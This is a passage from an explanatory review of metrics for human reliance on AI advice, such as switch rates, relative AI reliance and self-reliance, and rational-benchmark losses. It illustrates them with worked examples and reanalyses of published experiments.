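A smaller follow-up showed nine new participants a chart explaining each prediction and compared them with two groups of nine from the earlier experiment, one that had seen confidence scores and one that had seen neither scores nor explanations. The switch rate differed significantly among the three groups (p = .028) but the agreement rate did not (p = .537), although both were calculated from the same decisions. The group that saw confidence scores had a higher switch rate than either of the others, and explanations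 made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence about explanations, because there were only 27 participants and the explanation group was recruited separately. But it does show that whether a paper reports an effect can depend on which measure it uses.

### What to divide by

When participants could see the AI's prediction, Zhang and colleagues calculated the "switch percentage" by dividing switches by initial disagreements. For other participants, who had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction, it was the share of all trials they handed over. Some of these handovers did not change the answer, because the AI's prediction matched the participant's. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two percentages (p = .643), but only the first measures how people respond when they see that the AI disagrees with them.

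Dividing switches by all decisions can also mislead when everyone sees the advice. The user in the 100-decision example switched in 54% of initial disagreements, or 19% of all decisions. Suppose a new AI contradicts her in only 10 of 100 decisions, and she adopts its answer in 6 of them. Her switch rate rises to 60% of initial disagreements but falls to 6% of all decisions.

Descriptions of the switch rate are not always precise about the denominator. The main text of Raees and Papangelis's review describes it as the percentage of decisions in which users change their initial answer, while the formula in its appendix divides switches to the AI's answer by initial disagreements. The numerator can also differ, counting either all changes of answer or only switches to the AI's answer. With five options, a user who first disagrees with the AI in 35 cases might adopt its answer in 19 and move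 to a third answer in 4, which gives a rate of 66% by the first count and 54% by the second. With two options, every change of answer after a disagreement counts as a switch to the AI, even if the user would have made it on a second look without any advice.

Researchers also have to choose between pooling everyone's decisions and averaging each person's switch rate. If one person disagrees with the AI twice and switches both times, and another disagrees 18 times and switches in 6, the average of their switch rates is 67%, but the pooled rate is 40%. A person who never disagrees has no switch rate. Dividing the trials further leaves fewer disagreements for calculating each person's rate. Zhang and colleagues gave each participant eight trials at each of five levels of AI confidence. Someone who disagreed in two of the eight could only have a switch rate of 0%, 50% or 100% at that level.

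Even with the usual denominator, the switch rate can change while the user's behavior stays the same. In the 100 decisions, the user adopts the AI's answer in 60% of the disagreements where the AI is right (15 of 25) and 40% of those where it is wrong (4 of 10). If the AI were instead right in 10 of the disagreements and wrong in 25, the same user would switch 6 + 10 = 16 times, and the switch rate would fall from 54% to 46%. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance avoid this problem by measuring the two kinds of disagreement separately, but they require a ground truth.

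Behavior can also change while both rates stay the same. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested the effect of training people to judge their own confidence more accurately. The training did not significantly change agreement or switching, but when trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. They switched in different cases, and neither rate records which cases those are.

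### How answering first changes people

Measuring the switch rate requires asking people for an initial answer, which may change how they rely on the AI. They may defend that answer because they have committed to it, which should make them resist right and wrong advice alike. Being asked may also make them think about a problem they would otherwise have left to the AI, and this extra thought should mostly help them reject wrong advice.

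The evidence is mixed, though some of it looks more like general resistance to advice than a better ability to tell good advice from bad. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024), a paper on predicting how people respond to AI assistance, concludes from earlier experiments that making people deliberate before they see a recommendation can reduce over-reliance but may increase under-reliance. It cites the clinical imaging study *Who Goes First?* and a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Kokje and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their face-matching experiment. Withholding the advice at first showed some potential to reduce over-reliance but made under-reliance more likely, and overall performance was no better or worse than when the advice was on screen from the start. In signal detection terms, people's criterion seems to have shifted more than their sensitivity. However, the experiment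 can't isolate the effect of commitment, because some participants missed correct advice by never asking to see it.

The ChatGPT experiment with two puzzles fits this pattern less well. All the advice was right, so more resistance to it should have hurt the sequential group, but that group did better than the concurrent group. Perhaps attempting a puzzle helps people follow a correct explanation of it. The groups contained different people, though, so the gap could have other causes.

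Some researchers want the initial answer to influence behavior. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which compares users with an ideal decision-maker, assumes that people form their own prediction and that researchers have access to it, partly to rule out participants who anchor entirely on the AI. This is reasonable for studying how well people combine two opinions. But an experiment that discourages copying is a poor measure of how often people copy in ordinary use, where they may see an assistant's suggestion before thinking about the question. Asking participants for ratings may have similar effects. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) suggest that their participants used advice well partly because rating their confidence made them deliberate.

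Researchers can test for such effects by randomly assigning people to a sequential or a concurrent design and giving both groups the same questions and advice. Only the agreement rate can be measured in both groups, but its main weakness, coincidental agreement, matters less here because it should be about equal in the two. If the sequential group agreed with the AI in 84% of decisions and the concurrent group in 90%, the difference would probably be due to whether people answered before seeing the advice. The comparison would be harder to interpret if answering first also made people more accurate, because that would change how often they matched the AI by coincidence.

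### Estimating answers that nobody recorded

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *AI-Assisted Decision-making* that most experiments ask people to decide on their own before seeing the AI's advice, while in practice the advice is available from the start. They instead leave the advice on screen and infer reliance statistically, using a model of how people perform without help.

A simplified version of the idea needs only the earlier formula. Suppose people who answer certain questions unaided choose the AI's answer 65% of the time, and comparable people who can see its advice choose it 84% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives

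estimated switch rate = (aided agreement − unaided agreement) / (1 − unaided agreement)

or (0.84 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 54%. This is the same rate that the sequential record produced, but nobody had to commit to an initial answer. For the imaginary concurrent group that agreed in 90% of decisions, the estimate would be 71%.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had 132 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each person classified 192 images with an AI's suggestions beside the picture and 64 without, in alternating blocks of 48 and 16. Everyone saw the same 256 images in random order, so every image that some people classified with help was classified by others without it. Each person's suggestions came from one of three classifiers. One was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. All three classifiers improved people's accuracy.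 People who had the least accurate classifier also did better than it did, which they could not have done by always accepting its first choice.

A single person's data would give a very rough estimate of the switch rate. With 64 unaided and 192 aided decisions, and the agreement rates of 65% and 84%, the estimate would be 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 76%. Statistical models reduce this uncertainty by also using data from other people and other questions. Tejeda and colleagues' model also lets reliance vary from trial to trial with the confidence of the person and of the AI, so it can estimate, for instance, how much someone relies on a confident AI when she is unsure of her own answer.

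*Decoding AI's Nudge* applies the same reasoning to decisions based on a list of features. It fits a logistic model to decisions that people made alone. The model turns a weighted sum of the features into the probability of each of two answers. Because people weigh features differently, the method learns a range of plausible weights across the population. It gives a new person the average weights at first, then adjusts them to fit her decisions. Another part of the model represents how the AI's assistance shifts that independent judgment. *Mix and Match* represents the population as a mixture of several types of decision-maker instead of assuming one typical user, and infers the types from decisions made with assistance. An average switch rate or average weight of advice can hide differences between these types.

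All these estimates depend on unaided behavior being a good proxy for the judgment a person would have formed with the advice in view. She may not have formed one, or may have tried less hard because help was available. If her own answers would then have matched the AI's only 60% of the time, the true switch rate behind an agreement rate of 84% would be 0.24/0.40, or 60%, and the estimate of 54% would be too low. Researchers can't detect this from the aided decisions alone, because they can't distinguish answers she reached through her own reasoning from those she copied.

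### Rates without an answer key

Agreement and switch rates can be calculated without knowing the right answer. An insurer could calculate both for claims whose proper outcome is disputed, as long as it can match the clerks' decisions to the assistant's. Ibrahim and colleagues write that the two rates presume binary correctness and a known ground truth, but this is true of the over-reliance scores that researchers build from the rates, not of the rates themselves.

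Agreement and switch rates don't show whether people should have followed the advice. Suppose the answer key for the 100 decisions turned out to be wrong on every question. With two options, each right answer becomes wrong and each wrong answer becomes right. The agreement rate is still 84% and the switch rate still 54%, because no answer has changed. But the 15 corrections that the user made on the AI's advice are now errors, and the 4 errors are now corrections. Advice that seemed to raise her accuracy from 65% to 76% in fact lowered it from 35% to 24%. A high switch rate is still evidence that advice changed people's answers, after allowing for those who would have changed their minds anyway.

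Like weight of advice, the switch rate misses any influence on people who already agreed with the AI. With a chatbot, it may also be unclear what counts as a switch. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two options who accepts the assistant's argument but not its recommendation. An analyst who compared only her choice with the recommendation would record that she rejected the advice.

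## Scores for appropriate reliance when the right answer is known

With an answer key, researchers can separate the switches that correct an error from those that introduce one. The conventional definitions give two rates:

over-reliance = wrong AI answers that the user follows ÷ all wrong AI answers

under-reliance = right AI answers that the user rejects ÷ all right AI answers.

In the example with 100 decisions, the AI is wrong 20 times and the user's final answer matches the AI's in 14 of those cases, so over-reliance is 70%. The AI is right 80 times and the user's final answer differs from the AI's in 10 of those cases, so under-reliance is 12.5%.

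### Which cases to count

She had made 10 of the 14 shared errors before she saw any advice. If she had ignored the AI completely, her answers would still have matched 10 of its 20 wrong answers and differed from 25 of its 80 right ones, so she would have scored 50% for over-reliance and 31% for under-reliance.

A stricter measure counts over-reliance only when the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, and under-reliance only when the user was wrong at first and the AI was right.

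| Rate | All wrong or all right AI answers | Only cases where one of the two was right |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 14/20 = 70% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | 10/80 = 12.5% | 10/25 = 40% |

On the strict count, the user makes both mistakes at the same rate. The broad count raises her over-reliance rate because it includes errors that she and the AI shared from the start, and it lowers her under-reliance rate because the 55 right answers they shared are added to the denominator.

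The broad rates are the only ones a concurrent experiment can measure, and an insurer that wants to know how many of its assistant's errors end up in final decisions needs the 14/20 rate. But the broad rates don't work well for comparing studies, because how much people's errors overlap with the AI's varies from task to task.

It can be hard to tell which count a study used. Two papers by much the same team describe the 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos differently. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment's over-reliance measure as agreement with the AI's incorrect predictions, which is the broad count. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment as the one study that did not neglect initial answers, which implies the strict count.

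### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The 2023 paper builds its own scores on the strict count, but records successes instead of failures:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the user adopts the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the user was initially wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the user keeps a right answer ÷ cases in which the user was initially right and the AI wrong.

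The user in the example has a RAIR of 15/25 and an RSR of 6/10, both 60%. Strict under-reliance is 1 − RAIR, and strict over-reliance is 1 − RSR. The scores leave out the 65 decisions in which the user and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can observe whether she was relying on the AI or on herself.

Schemmer and colleagues treat the two scores separately because they describe different situations. Someone whose first answer was wrong has to learn enough from the advice to see that it is better, while someone whose first answer was right has to notice a flaw in the advice. Averaging the scores could also hide a trade-off, since a redesign that makes people follow all advice more often raises RAIR and lowers RSR. The two kinds of mistake can also have different consequences, such as an untreated fracture and an unnecessary scan.

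In signal detection terms, if we count only these disagreements, RAIR is the hit rate and 1 − RSR is the false alarm rate. The user follows 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so d′ is about 0.51 and c is 0. This means she has a modest ability to tell good advice from bad and no bias toward or against following the AI.

That conversion shows a weakness in the 2022 paper's threshold, which treats reliance as appropriate when both scores are better than random choice (above 50% with two options). A cautious user who follows 30% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice has an RSR of 90% but fails because her RAIR is 30%. Her d′ is 0.76, so she tells right advice from wrong better than the user in the example, who passes.

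### An experiment on explanations

Schemmer and colleagues used the two scores to test whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analyzed the answers of 199. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. For half of the participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

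| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = .05), and the fall in RSR was not significant (p = .54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance and did not simply make people follow more advice, which would also have lowered RSR significantly. The second conclusion is less secure, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a small fall in RSR.

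They also interpret the RSR of about 72% in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But the other score shows that this group followed only 29.6% of the right advice, about the same as the 28.1% of wrong advice it followed. This suggests that its high RSR reflects a reluctance to switch. The group with explanations followed 38.9% of the right advice and 30.5% of the wrong advice. A rough calculation from these averages puts d′ at 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them, and c at 0.56 and 0.40. People given explanations seem to have been slightly better at telling good advice from bad and slightly more willing to take advice.

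Participants' answers to a trust questionnaire fit this reading. Those who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, as expected if trust makes people more willing to follow advice, whether good or bad. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the assisted person does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, a standard neither group met. They use the two scores to reduce this standard to the condition that users keep right answers against wrong advice more often than they reject right advice. In the 100 decisions, the user keeps 6 right answers against wrong advice and rejects right advice 10 times, so the user finishes 4 points behind the AI.

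However, the condition only tests whether the assisted user beats the AI. If the user were more accurate than the AI, there might be 25 cases in which only she was right and 10 in which only the AI was. With the same scores of 60%, she would keep 15 right answers and reject correct advice 4 times, which satisfies the condition. But she would be right 76% of the time with advice and 80% without it.

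### Why higher accuracy may not mean better judgment

Raees and Papangelis found that final accuracy was the most common measure in their review, with 16 of 22 studies using it. Raees and Papangelis also count five studies that narrowed it to the cases where advice could matter:

accuracy within initial disagreements = right final answers after an initial disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements.

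The user in the example kept 6 right answers and adopted 15 from the AI, so she scores 21/35, or 60%. With two answer options, this score is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by how often each kind of disagreement occurs. RAIR has more weight here because the AI was right in 25 of the 35 disagreements. The table compares her with three other imaginary users who start from the same initial answers.

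| User | RAIR | RSR | d′ | Accuracy within disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original user | 60% | 60% | 0.51 | 60% | 76% |
| Switches at random in 80% of disagreements | 80% | 20% | 0 | 63% | 77% |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | Undefined | 71% | 80% |
| Follows 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong | 80% | 80% | 1.68 | 80% | 83% |

The user who switches at random cannot judge the advice, but she is more accurate than the original user on both measures. When questions have more than two options, the user and the AI can give different wrong answers. These cases lower accuracy within disagreements but are not counted in RAIR or RSR.

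Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general relationship for two-option questions in a concurrent design. If someone cannot tell right advice from wrong, then

expected accuracy = (1 − AI accuracy) + (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × agreement rate.

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who follows half of its advice at random is right 50% of the time. Following 90% of the advice raises the person's accuracy to 66%, and following all of it raises it to 70%. An explanation that merely made the AI more persuasive would therefore improve people's accuracy, as long as the AI was right more than half the time.

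The same gain in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behavior, which accuracy alone can't distinguish. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two interventions that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this AI. One lowers the agreement rate from 50% to 30%, and people then follow only correct advice. The other raises the agreement rate to 90%, and people then reject only correct advice.

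Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance across the whole set of decisions: a user over-relies if she agrees with the AI more often than the AI is right, and under-relies if she agrees less often. The user in the example agrees with the AI in 84% of decisions and the AI is right in 80%, so she over-relies slightly by this definition. Because the definition considers only how much advice she follows, a user who follows exactly 70% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time neither over-relies nor under-relies, even though her accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice she follows.

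To capture that difference, they propose a quality score, Q, which is 0 for the lowest accuracy possible at a given agreement rate and 1 for the highest. Q is less comparable across studies than it looks, because the score expected by chance depends on the agreement rate. If an AI is right 70% of the time, a person who chooses at random which advice to follow has an expected Q of 0.5 when following half of it and 0.3 when following 90%. A low Q may therefore mean only that people followed a lot of advice.

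Doing better than the AI doesn't prove good judgment either. Suppose a person receives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and follows seven at random. She has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. If she follows nine at random, the chance rises to 30%, because she beats the AI whenever the one she rejects is among the three wrong ones. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who follows less than 80% of its advice cannot beat it, however well she chooses what to reject.

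### Eight patterns and three views of them

RAIR and RSR use four of the eight possible combinations of initial answer, advice and final answer. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, use all eight and write each as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 011 is a user who was wrong, received right advice and adopted it. Raees and Papangelis map the patterns onto three views of appropriate reliance in the literature. The traditional view compares final answers with the advice, the appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, and the dominance view concerns whether the technology's influence on the user helped or harmed.

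| Pattern | Decisions in the example | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 10 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | 15 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 100 | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
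| 101 | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | 55 | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

The columns use "over-reliance" differently. It is a mistake by definition in the traditional view, but in the dominance view the user's 15 corrections are "beneficial over-reliance".

Of the 22 studies in the review, ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance without measuring under-reliance. Unless those five also reported RAIR, their readers cannot tell whether an intervention that reduced over-reliance also made people reject good advice.

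Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. This affects both the scores and how far the findings generalize. People who know little about a task are seldom right when the AI is wrong, which leaves few cases for calculating RSR, and they have little basis for judging the AI's advice.

The dominance view comes largely from research with clinicians. In the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. (The paper states a total of 330 participants, but its four groups add up to 314.) Two of the paper's scores are odds ratios. Automation bias compares the odds of pattern 100, in which the clinician gives up a right answer for a wrong one, with the odds of 101, in which she keeps it. Self-anchoring bias compares 010, in which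 she keeps a wrong answer despite right advice, with 011, in which she corrects it. Values above 1 mean the mistake is more common than the success. Across the 100 decisions, the two scores are 0.65 and 0.63.

| Study | Clinicians | Agreement rate | Switches to the AI's answer, as a share of all decisions | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
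| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| ECGs | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.02 | 6.94 |

The X-ray and MRI studies have almost the same agreement rate, but the orthopedists reading X-rays adopted the AI's answer six times as often as the radiologists reading MRI scans. The radiologists hardly ever gave up a right answer, and they kept wrong answers far more often than they corrected them. They appear to have resisted the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The orthopedists did well on both scores, but only seven took part, and each judged just 12 images.

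Cabitza and colleagues reanalyzed the same four studies, splitting the endoscopy data into three. Clinicians kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the AI contradicted them, and they failed to take right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This finding is useful because the literature measures over-reliance more often than under-reliance. But every study recorded a diagnosis before showing the advice, which may itself make people keep their first answer.

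They also combine the patterns into a single appropriate reliance score. They count 011, 101 and 001 as successes, add cases of 111 in which the user's confidence rose and cases of 000 in which it fell, and divide the total by the number of decisions. Unlike the switch rate, this score reflects advice that changes only a person's confidence. But confidence can outweigh everything else. In the 100 decisions, 21 are successes regardless of the user's confidence and another 65 could be, depending on how her confidence changes, so her score can range from 0.21 to 0.86. On the scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, that range goes from "poor" to "excellent" with no change in her answers. A doctor who starts at the top of the confidence scale can't become more confident, so her agreement with right advice would never count.

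The pooled score across the medical studies was 0.28, which they classify as poor. They report 0.17 for the ECG study, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52 for the same study, using a score with the same name and formula. Confidence ratings may explain the gap. Campagner and colleagues describe none for that study, and the score depends on how an analyst treats cases without them.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

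All the scores for resisting bad advice require cases where the advice was bad. In the 100 decisions, RSR is 60% but is based on only ten cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%. RAIR is also 60% but is based on 25 cases, which gives an interval of about 41% to 77%.

The problem gets worse as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the user 80%, and they err independently, the user will be right and the AI wrong on only 4% of questions. In an experiment with 20 questions, about 44% of participants would see no such question, so their RSR could not be calculated. Most of the others would see only one or two.

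Campagner and colleagues argue that their odds ratios reduce this uncertainty because the formulas use every decision, but the reduction is very small. If the user made another 900 decisions in which she and the AI agreed throughout, her automation bias score would change from 0.65 to 0.67 and its confidence interval would barely narrow, because the score would still depend on the 4 wrong answers she adopted and the 6 she resisted.

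A more effective remedy is to choose more questions that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used a hotel review classifier that was right 86% of the time, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of those each person saw. In a representative set of 16 reviews, the classifier would have been wrong on about two, and participants would have initially judged about one of those two correctly. The selected set gave each participant about four reviews that they initially judged correctly and the classifier got wrong.

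Selecting the reviews this way also makes the AI less accurate than it would normally be. Always adopting its answer would give 50% accuracy in the experiment and 86% on ordinary reviews, so a reluctance to switch to its answer would lower people's accuracy only a little in the experiment but much more on ordinary reviews. The participants saw no accuracy figures and received no feedback after two practice reviews, so they had little chance to notice how often the AI was wrong. In a longer experiment with feedback, people would learn to distrust it, and their scores would reflect how they rely on a much worse assistant than the one they would actually use.

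## Comparing users with a rational decision-maker

Any score based on an answer key judges a decision by how it turned out. If a clerk follows advice that was probably right and it happens to be wrong, her over-reliance rate goes up. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that she had no answer key when she decided. They compare her instead with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. (The conference version of their paper is *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.)

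### Good bets that fail

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had raised a similar objection with an example about bank loans. Two applications are identical, and the AI predicts that neither borrower will default. One repays and the other defaults. By the conventional definition, the loan officer should have followed the AI in the first case and rejected its advice in the second, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld call reliance judged this way outcome-graded. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which treats following the AI as appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and she has not over-relied if it turns out to be wrong.

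Judging by outcomes can also suggest the wrong remedy. Guo and colleagues point out that people with AI advice often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, which suggests they should follow it more. Yet in some of the same experiments, by the conventional scores, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less. Similarly, the user in the 100 decisions would have gained four points by always following the AI, but on the broad count she over-relies far more than she under-relies.

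### A benchmark without an answer key

Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between two predictions, the person's own and the AI's. The decision-maker sees a signal consisting of the case, both predictions and any explanation or confidence score. A payoff rule then scores the decision. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average payoff is accuracy.

The rational decision-maker knows how often each prediction is right for every possible signal, but not which is right in a given case. She chooses the prediction with the higher expected payoff.

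To apply this to the 100 decisions, suppose that the AI also displays high or low confidence. These are the 35 cases in which it disagreed with the user's initial answer:

| AI's confidence (invented) | Disagreements | AI right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Low | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A rational user follows the AI when its confidence is high and keeps her own answer when it is low. She is right in 27 of the disagreements (21 + 6) and in the 55 cases where she and the AI were both right from the start, for an accuracy of 82%.

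The actual user followed the AI in 19 disagreements, not 25. To measure how much this lowered her score, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible for someone who also follows the AI exactly 19 times. This imaginary user ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's prediction is expected to be than her own, and follows the AI in the top 19. Here, all 19 are high-confidence cases. She can expect to be right in 84% of these, in 16% of the 6 other high-confidence cases, and in 6 of the 10 low-confidence cases. That makes 15.96 + 0.96 + 6 = 22.92 right answers. Adding the 55 cases that she and the AI both get right gives an accuracy of 77.92%.

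| Quantity | Symbol | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | γ | Share of disagreements in which the user chooses the AI's prediction | 19/35 = 54% |
| Appropriate reliance level | γʳ | The rational user's reliance level | 25/35 = 71% |
| Rational baseline | R∅ | Expected payoff of always using the AI's prediction or always using the person's, whichever is higher | 80% |
| Rational benchmark | R | Expected payoff of choosing the better bet for each signal | 82% |
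| Value of complementation | Δ | R − R∅ | 2 points |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Rᵐ | Highest expected payoff at the actual user's reliance level | 77.92% |
| Behavioral performance | B | The actual user's payoff | 76% |
| Reliance loss | | (R − Rᵐ)/Δ | 2.04 |
| Discrimination loss | | (Rᵐ − B)/Δ | 0.96 |

The reliance level is the same as the switch rate. A user over-relies if her reliance level is above the appropriate level and under-relies if it is below. Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss compares the user with the mis-reliant benchmark, which follows the AI equally often, so it measures the performance lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

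Measuring these losses in payoffs shows how much each error matters. For example, if the user and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would produce the same accuracy, so a user far from the appropriate level would have lost nothing.

The user under-relies on the AI, with a reliance level of 54%. She finishes 6 points below the benchmark, and about two-thirds of that shortfall comes from following the AI too rarely. Yet her over-reliance rate on the strict count is 40%. The rational user has the same rate because she follows the AI in all the high-confidence disagreements, including the 4 where it is wrong. But the actual user rejects correct advice 10 times, compared with 4 times for the rational user. A company that responded to the 40% by warning users about the AI's mistakes could easily make this user's decisions worse.

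Under Schoeffer and colleagues' definition, the actual user slightly over-relies on the AI. The rational user over-relies more, because her 90% agreement rate exceeds the AI's accuracy by a larger margin.

### Three experiments analyzed again

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three published experiments. They plotted the losses without stating the values, so the results show only the losses' relative sizes.

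Guo and colleagues analyzed the hotel review experiment from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), using the five of its seven conditions in which people saw the AI's verdict. In all five, the AI alone did better than the people it advised. It also did better than a rational decision-maker who followed its advice only as often as they did, so even perfect judgment about which advice to follow would not have made up for following too little of it. Without that limit, a rational decision-maker would have scored only slightly higher than the AI, because people's unaided answers added little to the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

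Guo and colleagues also compared participants who saw the AI's accuracy with those who saw a heatmap explaining its verdict. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy. They suggest that this information helped people recognize when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. It is not obvious how, since an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review. One would expect it to change how often people follow the AI, not which verdicts they follow.

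*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an AI about as accurate as its participants, and the results were different. Guo and colleagues analyzed the part of the experiment that used four-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation, an explanation of its top answer, explanations of its top two answers, or a display that switched between one and two explanations. In every condition, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not add to this gain, and Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

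Participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but Guo and colleagues found that this over-reliance lowered their performance only slightly. Participants fell far below the rational benchmark mainly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. Persuading them to trust it less would therefore have helped little, and Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people tell where the AI is likely to succeed or fail.

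A display can also lead people to follow more advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four displays with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. The share of trials in which participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the AI's overall advice alone to 66.9% when the display added explanations and separate advice for each type of input. Responses to right advice differed significantly across the displays (p = .0008), but responses to wrong advice did not (p = .218). Participants improved by following the AI more often, but even with the best display they did worse than the 75% they would have achieved by always following it. The experiment did not calculate either loss, but these results are what one would expect if a design reduced reliance loss and left discrimination loss unchanged.

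The third experiment that Guo and colleagues analyzed, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction (the sequential design), and others saw it from the start (the concurrent design). The original study found no clear difference in performance between the two groups. Guo and colleagues report that people who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. This would mean that answering first brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely. The result is tentative because the appendix, which repeats the analysis with another method, describes the opposite pattern while stating that all the conclusions held.

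Participants in that experiment gave both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability of re-arrest. Guo and colleagues scored both with the rule 1 − (answer − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise, and concluded that people were better at giving probabilities. But this rule favors probabilities. Someone who correctly believes that a defendant has a 60% chance of re-arrest scores 0.76 on average by answering 0.6, and only 0.60 by answering yes. Advice improved people's scores when they gave probabilities but not when they answered yes or no, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

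### How sensitive the losses are

The method requires the person's own prediction for every case, which a concurrent experiment doesn't collect. In their formal descriptions of the hotel review and law test experiments, Guo and colleagues treat the human prediction as a draw from the answers people give to the same item. This may work on average but can misrepresent individuals. If the draw matches the AI's answer, the reliance level excludes the case, even if the AI changed that participant's mind.

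The benchmark also depends on which signals the analyst includes. One of the imaginary users in the previous section followed 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, and was right in 83% of decisions. The rational user was right in only 82%, so her discrimination loss is negative (−1.52). She may have noticed something in the claims that the AI's confidence did not reflect. The 82% is the maximum only for people who have no useful information beyond the AI's answer, their own answer and the confidence display.

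Adding the text of each claim to the signal makes every signal unique, because no two claims are alike. One observation per signal is too few to estimate how often the AI is right when that signal appears. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower bound for the benchmark. For the upper bound, they treat the observed data as the true distribution, so a rational decision-maker who sees a unique claim in effect knows its outcome. For the lower bound, they group similar signals and use separate test data to keep the groups from becoming too fine.

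The choice of benchmark can change which loss is larger. Under the upper bound, the rational user is right in all 35 disagreements in the example and scores 90%. The best possible user who follows the AI 19 times scores 84%. Reliance loss is then 0.6 and discrimination loss is 0.8, so the actual user's larger problem becomes choosing the wrong cases in which to follow the AI.

The upper bound also brings back the hindsight that the method was meant to remove, and Guo and colleagues used it for their main results. This matters for their central finding in the law test experiment, a large discrimination loss. They report that the finding also held with the lower bound, which makes it more credible.

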